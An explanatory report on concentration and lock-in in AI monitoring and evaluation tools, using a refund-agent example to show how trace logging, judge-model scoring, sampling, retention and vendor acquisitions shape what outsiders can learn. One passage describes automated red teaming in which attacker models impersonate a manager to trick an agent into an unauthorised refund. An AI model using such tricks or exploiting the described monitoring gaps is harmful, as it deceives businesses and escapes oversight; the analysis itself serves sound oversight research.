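# Market concentration in AI oversight tools and auditing, and what it does to independent scrutiny

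## How evidence about AI behaviour is made, and who can control it

AI oversight infrastructure is the set of tools, records, tests, access arrangements and organisations that people use to observe and judge how AI systems behave. It includes software that businesses buy to log what their own AI products do, and outside organisations that test the models trained by AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Regulators, courts, customers and researchers depend heavily on the evidence this infrastructure produces. If a few suppliers come to dominate, or if the companies under examination own the suppliers, a small group gains influence over what everyone else can find out.

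### From a refused refund to a dashboard

Suppose an online kitchen goods retailer uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can look things up and take actions, to handle refund requests. The retailer is a deployer, meaning it uses a model in its own business but did not train it. Its current policy allows returns within 30 days. On day 20, a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, searches the shop's documents, finds an old returns policy with a 14-day limit, and refuses the refund.

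A trace is the step-by-step record of what the agent received, did and returned. According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), a proposal for governing AI inside companies, a trace records which model ran, which agent called it, what the agent retrieved beforehand, whether software removed personal details, whether the output went through a quality or safety check, how long the call took and what it cost. Only some set-ups keep the full text. In the kettle example, the key step is retrieval, because that is where the old policy turns up. If the retailer's engineers chose not to log retrieved text, nobody can later tell whether the search went wrong or the model misread a date. Whoever decides what to log therefore has the first control over the evidence.

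The retailer sends its traces to a monitoring vendor, a company that sells software to collect, store and score them. The database company ClickHouse sells one such product, Langfuse, as a cloud service. According to Langfuse's *Access Control (RBAC)*, a "Viewer" at the retailer can read traces, a "Member" can also export them and add scores, and an "Admin" can delete them. LangChain, which sells the rival product LangSmith, also lets workspace administrators, but not editors, delete runs. Langfuse's *Data Deletion* describes how to delete every trace that matches a filter, so an administrator could search for refused refunds in March and delete all of those traces, along with their scores. Businesses have good reasons to delete traces in bulk, such as removing personal data or junk from testing, but they can use the same feature to remove embarrassing records.

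Records can also expire automatically. According to Langfuse's *Data Retention*, cloud customers can access their data for 30 days, 90 days or three years, depending on their plan. Administrators can set data to be permanently deleted after as few as three days. A company that runs the software on its own servers keeps all data indefinitely by default.

A customer can own its evidence and still lose access to it, because the vendor controls access to the records. Under ClickHouse's *General Terms and Conditions* (2026), the customer owns its data, and the vendor may process it only to run or repair the service or where the law requires. But ClickHouse's *Langfuse Cloud Addendum* (2026) allows the vendor to suspend a customer's access over a bill more than 30 days late, after ten days' notice, or over a material security risk. It also makes the customer solely responsible for retrieving its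 records before the contract ends. Terms like these are common in cloud software. ClickHouse's *Langfuse Cloud Sub-Processors and Affiliates* (2026) names Amazon Web Services as the host, so a third company physically stores the records.

The retailer has too many refund conversations for staff to read, say 40,000 a month, so software scores them. A fixed test might flag any refusal within 30 days of delivery, which would catch the kettle case. For qualities that are harder to define by rule, the retailer can use a second language model as a judge. Langfuse's *LLM-as-a-Judge* explains that the judge model is given the customer's message, the agent's reply and a written scoring guide, and returns a score with its reasoning. On live traffic, it is given only one step of the trace, unless the retailer's own software has copied in relevant text from other steps. A judge given only the final reply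 might well pass a clear, polite refusal that cites a 14-day policy. Langfuse also set 16 November 2026 as the date when its older evaluators, which customers attached to whole traces, would stop producing results on its cloud. A vendor's product decision can therefore change which faults a customer's tests can find.

Langfuse lets customers score a sample of their traffic instead of all of it. It estimates that each judgement costs $0.01 to $0.10, so scoring all 40,000 of the retailer's conversations once would cost $400 to $4,000 a month. Suppose the retailer samples 5%, or 2,000 conversations, and the agent wrongly refuses 200 customers a month, or 0.5%. About ten of those refusals would be in the sample. Langfuse says strong judge models agree with human reviewers 80–90% of the time on many qualities. At that rate, the judge model and human reviewers would disagree on 200 to 400 of the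 2,000 scores, and the ten wrong refusals would not stand out among them.

Managers might see a chart showing that 96% of replies passed. Whoever wrote the scoring guide, set the sampling rate and picked the judge model has already done most of the interpreting. If an engineer later changes the project's default judge model, every evaluator that relies on it switches at once, and the pass rate may jump even though the agent has not changed.

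### When someone outside asks

The customer with the cracked kettle has only the chat window, though in one real dispute that was enough. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death in November 2022, and Air Canada's chatbot suggested applying for the bereavement discount afterwards. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) recounts that airline staff then said this was not allowed. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and the airline had to pay, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. The screenshot showed what the chatbot had told Moffatt, but it could not have shown why, or how many other passengers got the same answer. The tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, ruled fifteen months after the booking. By then, a company on a plan that kept traces for 90 days could no longer have opened the trace in its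 vendor's dashboard.

A regulator has more leverage. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in March 2026, includes refund handling among the uses it discusses and holds a business responsible if its agent does something illegal. The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* lists testing and ongoing monitoring among the regulator's expectations, and HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) adds that the CMA's direct enforcement powers cover agents' conduct just as they cover people's. ClickHouse's terms let either party disclose confidential material to comply with the law or a court order. Otherwise, outsiders need the retailer's cooperation, because only the customer's own affiliates, agents and contractors may use the product, and solely for the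 customer's benefit. An auditor hired by the retailer could fit that description, but a journalist or an academic could not and would have to ask the retailer for an export.

The law also doesn't always require a record to exist. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. The duty begins on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A shop's refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

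These tools were intended for engineers, which is part of the difficulty. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, defines observability as capturing an agent's behaviour in a form that risk, compliance and audit teams can use as evidence. It finds that research on capturing behaviour served the engineers who operate agents rather than independent reviewers. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) adds that the platforms typically cover one application. If the refund agent hands a case to a warehouse agent on another system, the trace may stop there. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident ledger, a log in which later alterations can be detected. This would make it harder to delete records unnoticed, but the retailer would still choose what to record and, unless the law required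 otherwise, who could read it.

### Three kinds of control

Three separate powers are at work in the refund case, and they need not belong to the same party.

The most obvious way to control the evidence is to possess the traces, because whoever has them can keep them, delete them, let them expire or hand over a selection. In this case, that is mostly the retailer's administrators, with the vendor as custodian.

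Permission to examine the system is different from access to a trace, which records what happened but doesn't show what would have happened with another order. To learn whether the agent refuses everything older than 14 days, someone has to send it test orders. An outsider can type into the public chat, but only the retailer can give access to the order database, the agent's instructions and the document search. The underlying model belongs to an AI developer, and an evaluator would need the developer's permission to do more than ask questions and read the answers.

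An auditor might hold every trace and run every test it wanted, but still be unable to publish its findings because its contract requires it to give the report only to the retailer.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer under assessment or whoever supplies the infrastructure. It also requires the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts long enough to keep doing so.

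For the refund agent, that would mean an evaluator who picks the 500 test orders without the retailer's advice, reruns them after each change of model or policy, and publishes the failure rate whether or not the retailer approves. A single replay of the kettle conversation would prove little, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days. An evaluator whose access ends with the contract could not check the next version. Adan and colleagues also separate authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, data, funding and model access it runs on. They apply this distinction to joint tests by national AI institutes, some of which wrote tasks that others ran.

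### Two markets

Vendors sell many different monitoring tools to thousands of deployers. *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes LangSmith, Helicone, LangWatch, PromptLayer and several more, most of them built on the same base of metrics, logs and traces. The buyer is usually checking its own product and can, in principle, switch vendors.

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Outside organisations that test those models or examine a developer's safety practices need access that only the developer can grant. Often the developer also picks and pays the evaluator. A developer can publish test results without letting others reproduce them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded Anthropic's safety policy at 90% for sharing test results with interested parties but 50% for replication by third parties, because the policy did not require that anyone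 outside the company repeat the tests.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers hold most of a market. Competition authorities usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one supplier's share in per cent. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Imagine five monitoring vendors with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%. Their market scores 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. If the two smallest merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, 2 × 15 × 10 = 300, to 2,550. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the US agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the market above that line and adds more than 100 points. The companies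 can try to rebut the presumption. The guidelines are in current use for AI: Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission was relying on them.

The index does not change when an AI developer with no monitoring product of its own buys an oversight tool vendor. If it buys the vendor with 30%, the change is 2 × 30 × 0 = 0, and the score stays at 2,250. Yet the developer now owns the tool in which many deployers record how its competitors' models behave. This is vertical integration, in which a company owns a tool or service at another stage of its supply chain. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 5* treats it separately. It covers whether the merged company could gain by denying rivals a product, degrading it, worsening its terms or limiting how well it works with other software, and whether the company would gain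 access to rivals' sensitive information. Traces of a competitor's failures would seem to count as sensitive information. A contract like ClickHouse's would forbid the new owner to exploit them, but the agencies say they are unlikely to credit promises that run against a company's incentives. The analysis is also limited to harm to competition and is not designed to measure whether the public can still learn how a model behaves.

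The index doesn't measure control over access. Ten evaluators with 10% of the work each would score 1,000, well below the threshold, but if all ten needed the same developer's permission to run a test, that developer could shut out any of them. The index also doesn't measure how hard it is to switch suppliers. Six monitoring vendors with equal shares score 1,667, even if a retailer would have to abandon two years of traces and rebuild its tests to move from one to another.

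## Why changing monitoring vendor is costly, and when that matters

Suppose the kitchen goods retailer has sent its traces to one monitoring vendor for two years and now wants to leave, perhaps because a rival is cheaper or has better tests. Its switching cost is everything it loses or has to spend on the move, apart from the new vendor's price. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economics, attributes such costs to investments that a buyer made for one seller and has to repeat for the next. A customer is locked in when its switching cost keeps it with a vendor it would otherwise leave.

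### What the retailer has to redo

Changing the code is usually the quickest part of switching vendors. The retailer's software contains instructions that send each step of the refund agent's work to the vendor. In Langfuse's guide for customers leaving Braintrust, a rival, programmers replace one software wrapper with another. If the retailer already records traces in OpenTelemetry, an open standard, it only has to change the address the traces are sent to and the access keys. Langfuse calls this step "usually a same-day change" for customers of another rival, Arize AX. Latitude, a competing vendor, tells new customers to allow an afternoon for a single service.

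These estimates come from the vendors that customers would switch to, and a quick change can go wrong without anyone noticing. Langfuse's default filter keeps calls to the language model but can drop steps recorded by the customer's own code, such as tool calls, until an engineer adds them to a list. The refund agent's document search could be one of those steps. Traces would still arrive and the dashboard would look normal, but the step that explains the kettle refusal would be missing.

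Old traces can be hard to move between vendors. According to Langfuse, most teams leave their history with the old vendor until its retention period runs out, and start afresh with the new one. Customers leaving Braintrust can export selected logs and load them into Langfuse, but those leaving Arize AX have no ready-made import. Latitude offers to import history from Langfuse, LangSmith and Braintrust. Langfuse charges its normal fees for incoming data, even when a customer moves records between two Langfuse projects. Humanloop (2025) gave customers less than eight weeks' notice when it closed its monitoring platform after joining Anthropic. They could export everything, but Humanloop warned that they might have to restructure the files to suit their next tool.

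Langfuse advises against importing everything because stale traces have little value. That is sensible for an engineer fixing the current agent, but a customer disputing a refusal from last year needs old traces, and so does a researcher checking whether the agent has improved.

The retailer also loses its baseline, the earlier score it compares new ones with. If 96% of replies passed under the old judge model and 93% pass under the new one, the agent may be no worse than before. Langfuse considers comparisons of scores across tools "shaky" and recommends rerunning the latest tests right after the move. LayerLens' *From LangSmith*, a guide to moving to its Stratix product, recommends running both systems on the same data for one to two weeks and investigating any difference above 5%. This shows how the two sets of scores compare at the time of the switch, but it does not convert the previous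 two years of scores to the new scale. If the retailer adjusts the new judge until it agrees with the old one, the new judge may copy the old one's mistakes.

Test cases are easy to move between vendors because most tools store the question, expected answer and notes in similar fields. Fixed checks written in ordinary code are also easy to move, and Langfuse can run scorers built with autoevals, an open-source library, without changes. Scoring prompts take longer to move. Customers leaving Arize AX have to recreate their judge models, and LayerLens sets aside days four to eight of its migration schedule for rebuilding evaluators. The customer sorts the evaluators by type, copies each scoring guide across and changes the placeholders that tell the judge which text to read. Under Langfuse's guide, users of Promptfoo, a testing tool, do similar sorting, turning fixed checks into code and model-graded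 checks into judge prompts.

The retailer may also have to show its records to a regulator or a court. If it doesn't move the old traces to the new system, it has to either keep the old account open for as long as it might need them or export an archive and make sure someone can still read it. LayerLens advises customers to document the date of the switch for audit. An auditor investigating complaints from before and after that date will have to work with two systems, which may score the same refusal differently.

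Finally, staff have to learn new screens, permissions and review queues. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish these learning costs from transactional costs. Once the retailer's staff know both tools, they can return to the old one without retraining, but the retailer would have to pay to move its records again.

According to LayerLens, most teams finish the move in two to four weeks. If the retailer needs ten days of an engineer's time at $600 a day, the move costs $6,000 in labour. Langfuse listed Braintrust's cheapest paid plan at $249 a month in July 2026, so the labour would equal about two years of fees on that plan. For a retailer with a larger bill, it would equal fewer months of fees, unless the retailer also had more tests to rebuild.

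### Cheap at first, expensive later

Vendors set their prices knowing that customers who have settled elsewhere are hard to win back. In *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, Klemperer (1987) analysed two firms that sell somewhat different products over two periods to customers who face a switching cost in the second. Farrell and Klemperer give a simpler version that takes a few lines to solve.

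Two vendors offer identical monitoring. Each spends c to serve the retailer for one period. The retailer wants monitoring in both periods and would have to spend s to change vendor between them. It values monitoring at more than c + s. Neither vendor can commit in advance to a second-period price. For simplicity, money is worth the same in both periods.

We can solve this by working backwards from the second period. The rival cannot charge less than c in that period without making a loss, so switching would cost the retailer at least c + s in total. The incumbent can therefore charge just under c + s and keep the customer, which gives it a second-period profit of s.

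In the first period, both vendors know that winning the retailer will be worth s later. Each is willing to lose up to s to get it. If one asks for more than c − s, the other can undercut it and still come out ahead, so competition drives the first price down to c − s. The total is:

(c − s) + (c + s) = 2c

With c = 100 and s = 60, the retailer pays 40 and then 160, or 200 in total. Without switching costs it would have paid the same total, at 100 per period. The vendor loses 60 in the first period and makes it back in the second. The retailer gets the early discount even if it doesn't foresee the increase, because the vendors compete for its business.

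This result depends on vendors being able to offer a large enough discount. If s were 150, the first price would have to be −50, and a vendor that paid people to sign up would attract many who never meant to stay. If vendors instead offer a free first period, the retailer pays 0 and then 250, which is 50 more than it would have paid without switching costs. Free tiers are common in this market, and Langfuse's covers 50,000 units of data a month. That is consistent with vendors investing in future customers, although free tiers also let engineers try a product before buying it. Farrell and Klemperer give further reasons why early discounts may fall short, such as vendors spending their expected profits on marketing.

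Real markets also constantly gain new customers. *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988) models two firms facing successive generations of buyers. In equilibrium, the firm with locked-in customers typically concentrates on them and leaves new buyers to its rival. Switching costs therefore encourage entry by firms that want new customers, so a monitoring market could have many young vendors even if most established customers could not move at a reasonable cost.

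### Who loses when the retailer breaks even

Only the retailer gets the early discount, even though the customer with the cracked kettle, a regulator or a researcher may rely on the same traces.

Farrell and Klemperer note that sellers can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as well as high prices. Suppose that in the second period the vendor saves on storage by cutting retention from 90 days to 30. The retailer's engineers mostly look at last week's traces, so it would pay only 20 to restore the longer period. It stays as long as this 20 and any price increase together come to less than the 60 it would cost to switch. The retailer may have paid less at the start because vendors expected to make such savings. A shopper who complains after 45 days finds that the trace has been deleted, though any discount went to the retailer.

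A price increase can also lead customers to keep less evidence. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of a printer that sells below cost but needs expensive ink, so its owner prints too little. A retailer that pays by volume may likewise keep too few traces. Langfuse lets customers keep a fixed share of them, and suggests that 10% is often enough for monitoring busy services. If the refund agent wrongly refuses 200 customers a month, a 10% setting would keep the traces of about 20, and the other 180 could not get a trace of their case from anyone.

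Outsiders could lose in these ways even without switching costs, because the retailer might choose short retention or light sampling for its own reasons. Lock-in makes things worse when the retailer does want good evidence, because it will tolerate a decline worth up to 60 before it leaves. But cloud vendors generally sell the same product to old and new customers, so a vendor that wants to win new ones can't let the product deteriorate too far.

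### How lock-in can weaken monitoring

The two-period model is about prices. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) examine how lock-in affects safety. Their model has an AI vendor (such as the developer whose model runs the refund agent), a deployer (such as the retailer), and a regulator that follows fixed rules.

The AI vendor moves first. It chooses how easy its system is to check (which Burnat and Davidson call auditability) and how much to invest in making harm less likely (mitigation). The deployer sees both choices, decides whether to buy, and chooses how closely to monitor. Harm may then occur, and more auditability and more monitoring both raise the chance of finding usable evidence of it. With that evidence, the regulator can penalise the AI vendor and the deployer can recover part of its loss.

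The chance of harm is θ − e, where θ is the initial risk and e is mitigation. With the values in their worked example, the chance of evidence is:

p = 1 − exp(−t − m)

Here t is auditability and m is monitoring. The AI vendor gains from the sale, pays for auditability and mitigation, and expects a penalty proportional to (θ − e)(p + Δ). Δ is the strength of independent audit, meaning detection that doesn't depend on the deployer's monitoring or on access that the AI vendor controls. The deployer gains from using the system and pays for integration and monitoring. It also expects a loss proportional to:

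(θ − e) × [1 − p × δ/(1 + s)]

Lock-in reduces the last fraction, the share of its loss that a deployer recovers once it has evidence. A deployer that could leave freely would recover a share δ. A locked-in deployer has less bargaining power, so it recovers δ/(1 + s). Here s is an index of lock-in, not a sum of money, so it can't be compared with the 60 above. If δ is 1, the deployer recovers half its loss at s = 1 and a tenth at s = 9.

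A deployer that recovers less has less reason to pay for monitoring. Less monitoring makes evidence less likely, so the AI vendor expects a smaller penalty and spends less on mitigation. The vendor also provides only the auditability its buyers require, because going further would cost money and expose it to more penalties. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, meaning that the AI vendor satisfies the visible requirement while doing less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

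In their worked example, the risk without mitigation is 0.6 and the required auditability is 0.2. With s = 9 and no independent audit, monitoring is 0.03, mitigation is 0.23 and expected harm is 0.37. Reducing s to 1 raises monitoring to 0.10 and mitigation to 0.33, which lowers expected harm to 0.27. With s = 1 and an independent audit of strength 1, expected harm is zero.

That last result comes from changing two things at once, and the audit accounts for most of the difference from the starting point. Burnat and Davidson prove that a strong enough audit eliminates proxy compliance at any level of lock-in. In their example the threshold is 0.42 whatever the value of s, because once the AI vendor has removed all the risk, the deployer has nothing left to monitor. Lock-in still matters if audits are weaker than that, as the same equations show when Δ is 0.2.

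| Lock-in (s) | Independent audit (Δ) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An audit contribution of 0.42 is a high requirement. In the first row, the ordinary chance of evidence is only about 0.21, so an independent audit would have to add twice that. Burnat and Davidson warn that a ceremonial or captured audit adds little.

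The numbers in the example are illustrative and were not estimated from data. The model has one AI vendor and no repeat dealings, so it leaves out reputation. It also assumes that the deployer monitors only to recover losses from the AI vendor. A real retailer also monitors to fix its own returns policy, document search and instructions to the agent. If it can't leave a poor AI model, it might monitor more closely to work around the faults. It is therefore plausible that lock-in weakens monitoring, but the effect could be much smaller than in the example, and lock-in could even increase monitoring.

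### If the monitoring tool is the sticky product

Burnat and Davidson's model describes lock-in to the AI developer, not to the monitoring vendor. A retailer that can't easily leave its monitoring tool may still be free to leave the developer whose model runs its refund agent. Keeping the same tool could even make that switch easier, because the retailer can run the same tests on a replacement model and compare the scores directly. The developer would therefore still have a reason to act on the retailer's complaints.

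A monitoring tool that is hard to replace could in theory do as much damage as a model that is hard to replace, provided that the tool's vendor uses its position to make each extra bit of monitoring more expensive or less useful. In Burnat and Davidson's equations, the deployer weighs the share of its loss that it can recover against the cost of monitoring. At s = 1, it can recover half. If monitoring then becomes five times as expensive, the effect is the same as raising s to 9, because half divided by five is a tenth, and expected harm returns to 0.37. A higher flat fee wouldn't have this effect, because recording one more trace would still cost nothing extra.

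Lock-in also makes independent audit less effective as a remedy. The theorem about strong audit assumes that lock-in can't weaken detection, but an auditor who only reads the traces in the retailer's tool depends on that tool. If it drops the document search or deletes traces after 30 days, the auditor misses the same evidence as everyone else. To avoid this dependence, the auditor would need to gather its own evidence, for example by sending test orders to the refund agent and recording the replies itself. And if an AI developer owned the tool, the company facing the penalty would also influence the chance of the evidence being found.

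### Switching costs can also lower prices

Many economists dispute that switching costs are bad for customers. The two-period model exaggerates the later price increase because it ignores everything after the second period. A rival that expects to keep the retailer for years has good reason to pay the retailer's switching costs.

In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006) studied a market with no final period and found an equilibrium for identical products in which the incumbent's price exceeds its cost by (1 − β) times the switching cost, where β is today's value of a dollar earned next period. With a cost of 100, a switching cost of 60 and β = 0.9, the price is 106, far below the 160 in the two-period model. If the incumbent charged more, a rival could subsidise a customer's move and recoup the money over time. Monitoring vendors already subsidise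 moves in a small way by writing detailed migration guides for their rivals' customers and offering to help them switch.

When products differ and customers sometimes switch despite the cost, switching costs can lower prices. A vendor wants to charge its existing customers more, which economists call harvesting, but it also wants to win customers who will stay, which pushes its price down. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi estimated switching costs from shoppers' purchases of orange juice and margarine, where the cost is mostly habit, and found them to be 15–60% of the purchase price. In the version of their paper published in 2009, simulated prices were as much as 18% lower with switching costs than without them.

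Cabral (2009), in *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, explained why small switching costs tend to lower average prices. The firm that has the customer raises its price a little and its challenger cuts its price by the same amount, so the average stays about the same if each is equally likely to make the sale. Both firms also cut their prices to win a customer who will be worth more later, which brings the average down. The argument requires the firms to be similar and the switching cost to be small. When the cost is large, the increase in what existing customers are charged outweighs these cuts, and prices end up higher than they would be without switching costs.

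It is hard to say which case monitoring resembles. The retailer's $6,000 switching cost is about twice a year's fees on the $249 plan, compared with 15–60% for orange juice. Dubé and colleagues still found lower prices when they scaled up their estimates several times, so a ratio of two doesn't show whether prices would rise. But they also found that prices start to rise at lower switching costs when products are more alike, and Langfuse describes its own concepts and Braintrust's as matching "almost one-to-one". The number of vendors matters too. *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* concludes that switching costs are a worry only in concentrated markets, because in the long run they increase competition between firms of similar size. If that is right, the retailer has little reason to fear higher prices while many vendors are competing for its business.

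All of this work concerns prices, but a retailer that gets a low price may still lose its old traces when it switches vendors, or accept shorter retention when it stays. The restraint on vendors also depends on their wanting future customers. When Dubé and colleagues removed that motive from their simulation, prices always rose with switching costs. A vendor also lacks that motive if its new owner plans to close the product or use it mainly in-house.

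### What coding agents change

The other objection is that AI agents can now do much of the work of switching. An agent can replace the recording code, copy the test cases, rewrite the scoring prompts and convert exported files into a new format. Langfuse publishes documentation written for AI agents, along with a package of instructions, called a skill, for using its product. Tessl's *Langfuse Migration Deep Dive* is a similar package for moving to Langfuse from other platforms, with patterns for running both systems in parallel. Tessl lists no test results for this package, so it doesn't show how much time an agent would save.

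If agents cut the retailer's switching cost from 60 to 10, prices in the two-period model become 90 and 110 instead of 40 and 160. The retailer still pays 200 in total, but it will now leave over a decline in quality worth more than 10, where before it would have tolerated a decline worth up to 60. This protects people outside the contract to the extent that the retailer cares about the same things they do.

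Agents could also repair some of the damage to baselines. If the old traces transfer, an agent can have the new judge model score a sample of them, which puts last year's and this year's results on the same scale. Langfuse estimates $0.01 to $0.10 per judgement, so rescoring 2,000 old conversations would cost $20 to $200. Someone would still have to check a sample by hand, because an agent could easily overlook a missing document search if every trace appeared to transfer normally.

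The remaining costs have little to do with labour. An agent can't recover a trace that the old vendor has deleted, or export records after the vendor has closed the account. Vendors can also respond by making switching harder. Klemperer recalls that Gillette repeatedly changed the design of its razors so that other manufacturers couldn't sell blades to fit them. A monitoring vendor could similarly limit how fast customers can export their records, or leave the scores out of the exported files.

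## Testing and monitoring tools bought by AI developers and data companies

A monitoring vendor that wants new customers has a reason to treat its existing ones well, but a company that buys the vendor may have other goals. Between March 2025 and October 2026, larger companies took over at least eight makers of tools for testing AI systems or recording what they do. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which tests applications built on models from OpenAI or its competitors. ClickHouse, a database company, bought Langfuse, the trace recorder in the refund example.

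### OpenAI and Promptfoo

Ian Webster wrote the first version of Promptfoo as a side project while leading a team at the chat company Discord, which was adding AI features for 200 million users. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Webster had found that existing security scanners couldn't deal with a chatbot that promised a user something it had no authority to deliver. Webster and Michael D'Angelo turned the project into a company in 2024.

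To run an ordinary test, an engineer writes a file listing the prompts, the models, the test cases and the checks each answer must pass. For the refund agent, a test case might be a complaint on day 20 about a cracked kettle, with a check that the reply offers a refund. Promptfoo runs the case on each model and shows the answers side by side, so the retailer could compare a model from OpenAI with one from Anthropic. According to Promptfoo, these tests run entirely on the user's machine, although the prompts must still be sent to the model being tested.

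Promptfoo can also attack an application to find its weaknesses, which security engineers call red teaming. According to Insight Partners' *How Promptfoo is restoring trust and security in generative AI* (2025), it uses AI models that behave like attackers and send messages through the application's chat window or programming interface. One model might pose as a store manager and request a refund from the refund agent for a kettle that nobody bought. If the agent issues it, Promptfoo records the conversation, analyses why the trick worked and refines the attack to look for deeper flaws.

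Published counts of Promptfoo's users conflict. When the company raised $18.4 million in July 2025, Insight Partners' *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million Series A to Build Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025) reported over 100,000 developers and more than 30 Fortune 500 companies. The founders' own post, *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack* (Webster and D'Angelo), reported 125,000 developers, with "more than 30" Fortune 500 companies in one paragraph and "40+" in another. By December, Insight Partners was reporting 200,000 developers and over 80 companies. The founders' March 2026 announcement of the sale, *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* (Webster and D'Angelo), reported more than 350,000 developers in total, 130,000 of them active each month, and teams at more than 25% of the Fortune 500, or at least 125 companies. The Next Web repeated the July 2025 figures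 in its report on the sale, while Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* gave 150,000 developers.

Some of the increase is probably real growth, but the definition also changed. In July 2025 the founders counted companies that ran Promptfoo in production. In March 2026 they counted companies where "teams" relied on it, which could include a large bank where one group uses the free version. The figure of 130,000 monthly users is the best guide to current use, though it also comes from the company.

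OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo but did not disclose the price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Investors had valued Promptfoo at $86 million in July 2025, and it had 23 staff at the time of the sale. In *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo*, OpenAI (2026) promised to keep building the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo added that it would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI. It has kept its old licence and still lists Anthropic's models among those it can compare.

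OpenAI's larger plan is to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents inside businesses. It launched Frontier in February 2026 and named Uber and the insurer State Farm among the early customers. It wants the platform to include automated red teaming as standard, along with reports that document the tests for risk and compliance staff. If the retailer moved its refund agent to Frontier and used an OpenAI model, one company would supply the model, run the agent, test it and produce the record of the tests.

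### OpenAI closes its older testing tool

OpenAI already had a testing product called Evals, which customers used through its website. In June 2026, it announced that it would close Evals and recommended Promptfoo instead. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing tests became read-only on 31 October, and OpenAI scheduled the full shutdown for 30 November.

Customers who want to keep their tests have to rebuild them. *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how to recreate the prompts, test cases and checks by hand. OpenAI warns that some scores may differ between the two systems and advises customers to validate any judge model they recreate. In *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's forum, cboisen describes looking for a button to export a test that Promptfoo could run and finding only a download of past results. Another user explained that such a file doesn't contain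 enough information to recreate the test. A customer could therefore have a record that its agent passed a test but be unable to repeat it later.

The closure could also leave gaps in testing that nobody notices. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) points out that a test that never ran can be harder to spot than one that failed, because the software that approves new releases may still show a pass.

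Customers who move from Evals to Promptfoo may eventually depend less on OpenAI. Evals kept tests and results on OpenAI's platform, but Promptfoo keeps them in a file that customers can store with their own code and run themselves.

### ClickHouse and Langfuse

ClickHouse announced on 16 January 2026 that it had bought Langfuse. *ClickHouse welcomes Langfuse* (ClickHouse, 2026) reported that Langfuse had more than 23.1 million installs a month and users at 63 of the Fortune 500. Ten days later, *Open-source LLM Observability* (2026), from Orrick, the law firm that had represented Langfuse, gave the same Fortune 500 figure but reported 26 million installs and more than 2,000 paying customers. Langfuse's *Press & Media* now lists 65 million installs a month and users at 129 of the Fortune 500.

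Install counts greatly overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download a package again each time they build or test a program. But the number of Fortune 500 companies using Langfuse roughly doubled after the sale, so there is no sign that large companies abandoned it because of its new owner.

Before the acquisition, Langfuse kept its traces in ClickHouse's database and was one of ClickHouse's large cloud customers. Clemens, Marc and Max (2026), in *Langfuse joins ClickHouse*, wrote that they had not planned to sell and had offers from investors for a new funding round. The whole team moved to ClickHouse. The founders told customers that the cloud service and support would stay the same and that there were "no planned changes to licensing", which describes an intention at the time and doesn't bind ClickHouse. ClickHouse said Langfuse would remain "100% open-source",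 but also said the MIT licence applied to "core features", which leaves room to sell other features under different terms.

Langfuse has so far made it easier for customers to take their evidence elsewhere. In autumn 2026, it added an option to include details of each score, and of the evaluator that produced it, in scheduled exports to a customer's own storage (Langfuse, 2026). Customers who switch this on can keep a copy of much of the evidence they would otherwise lose if they left.

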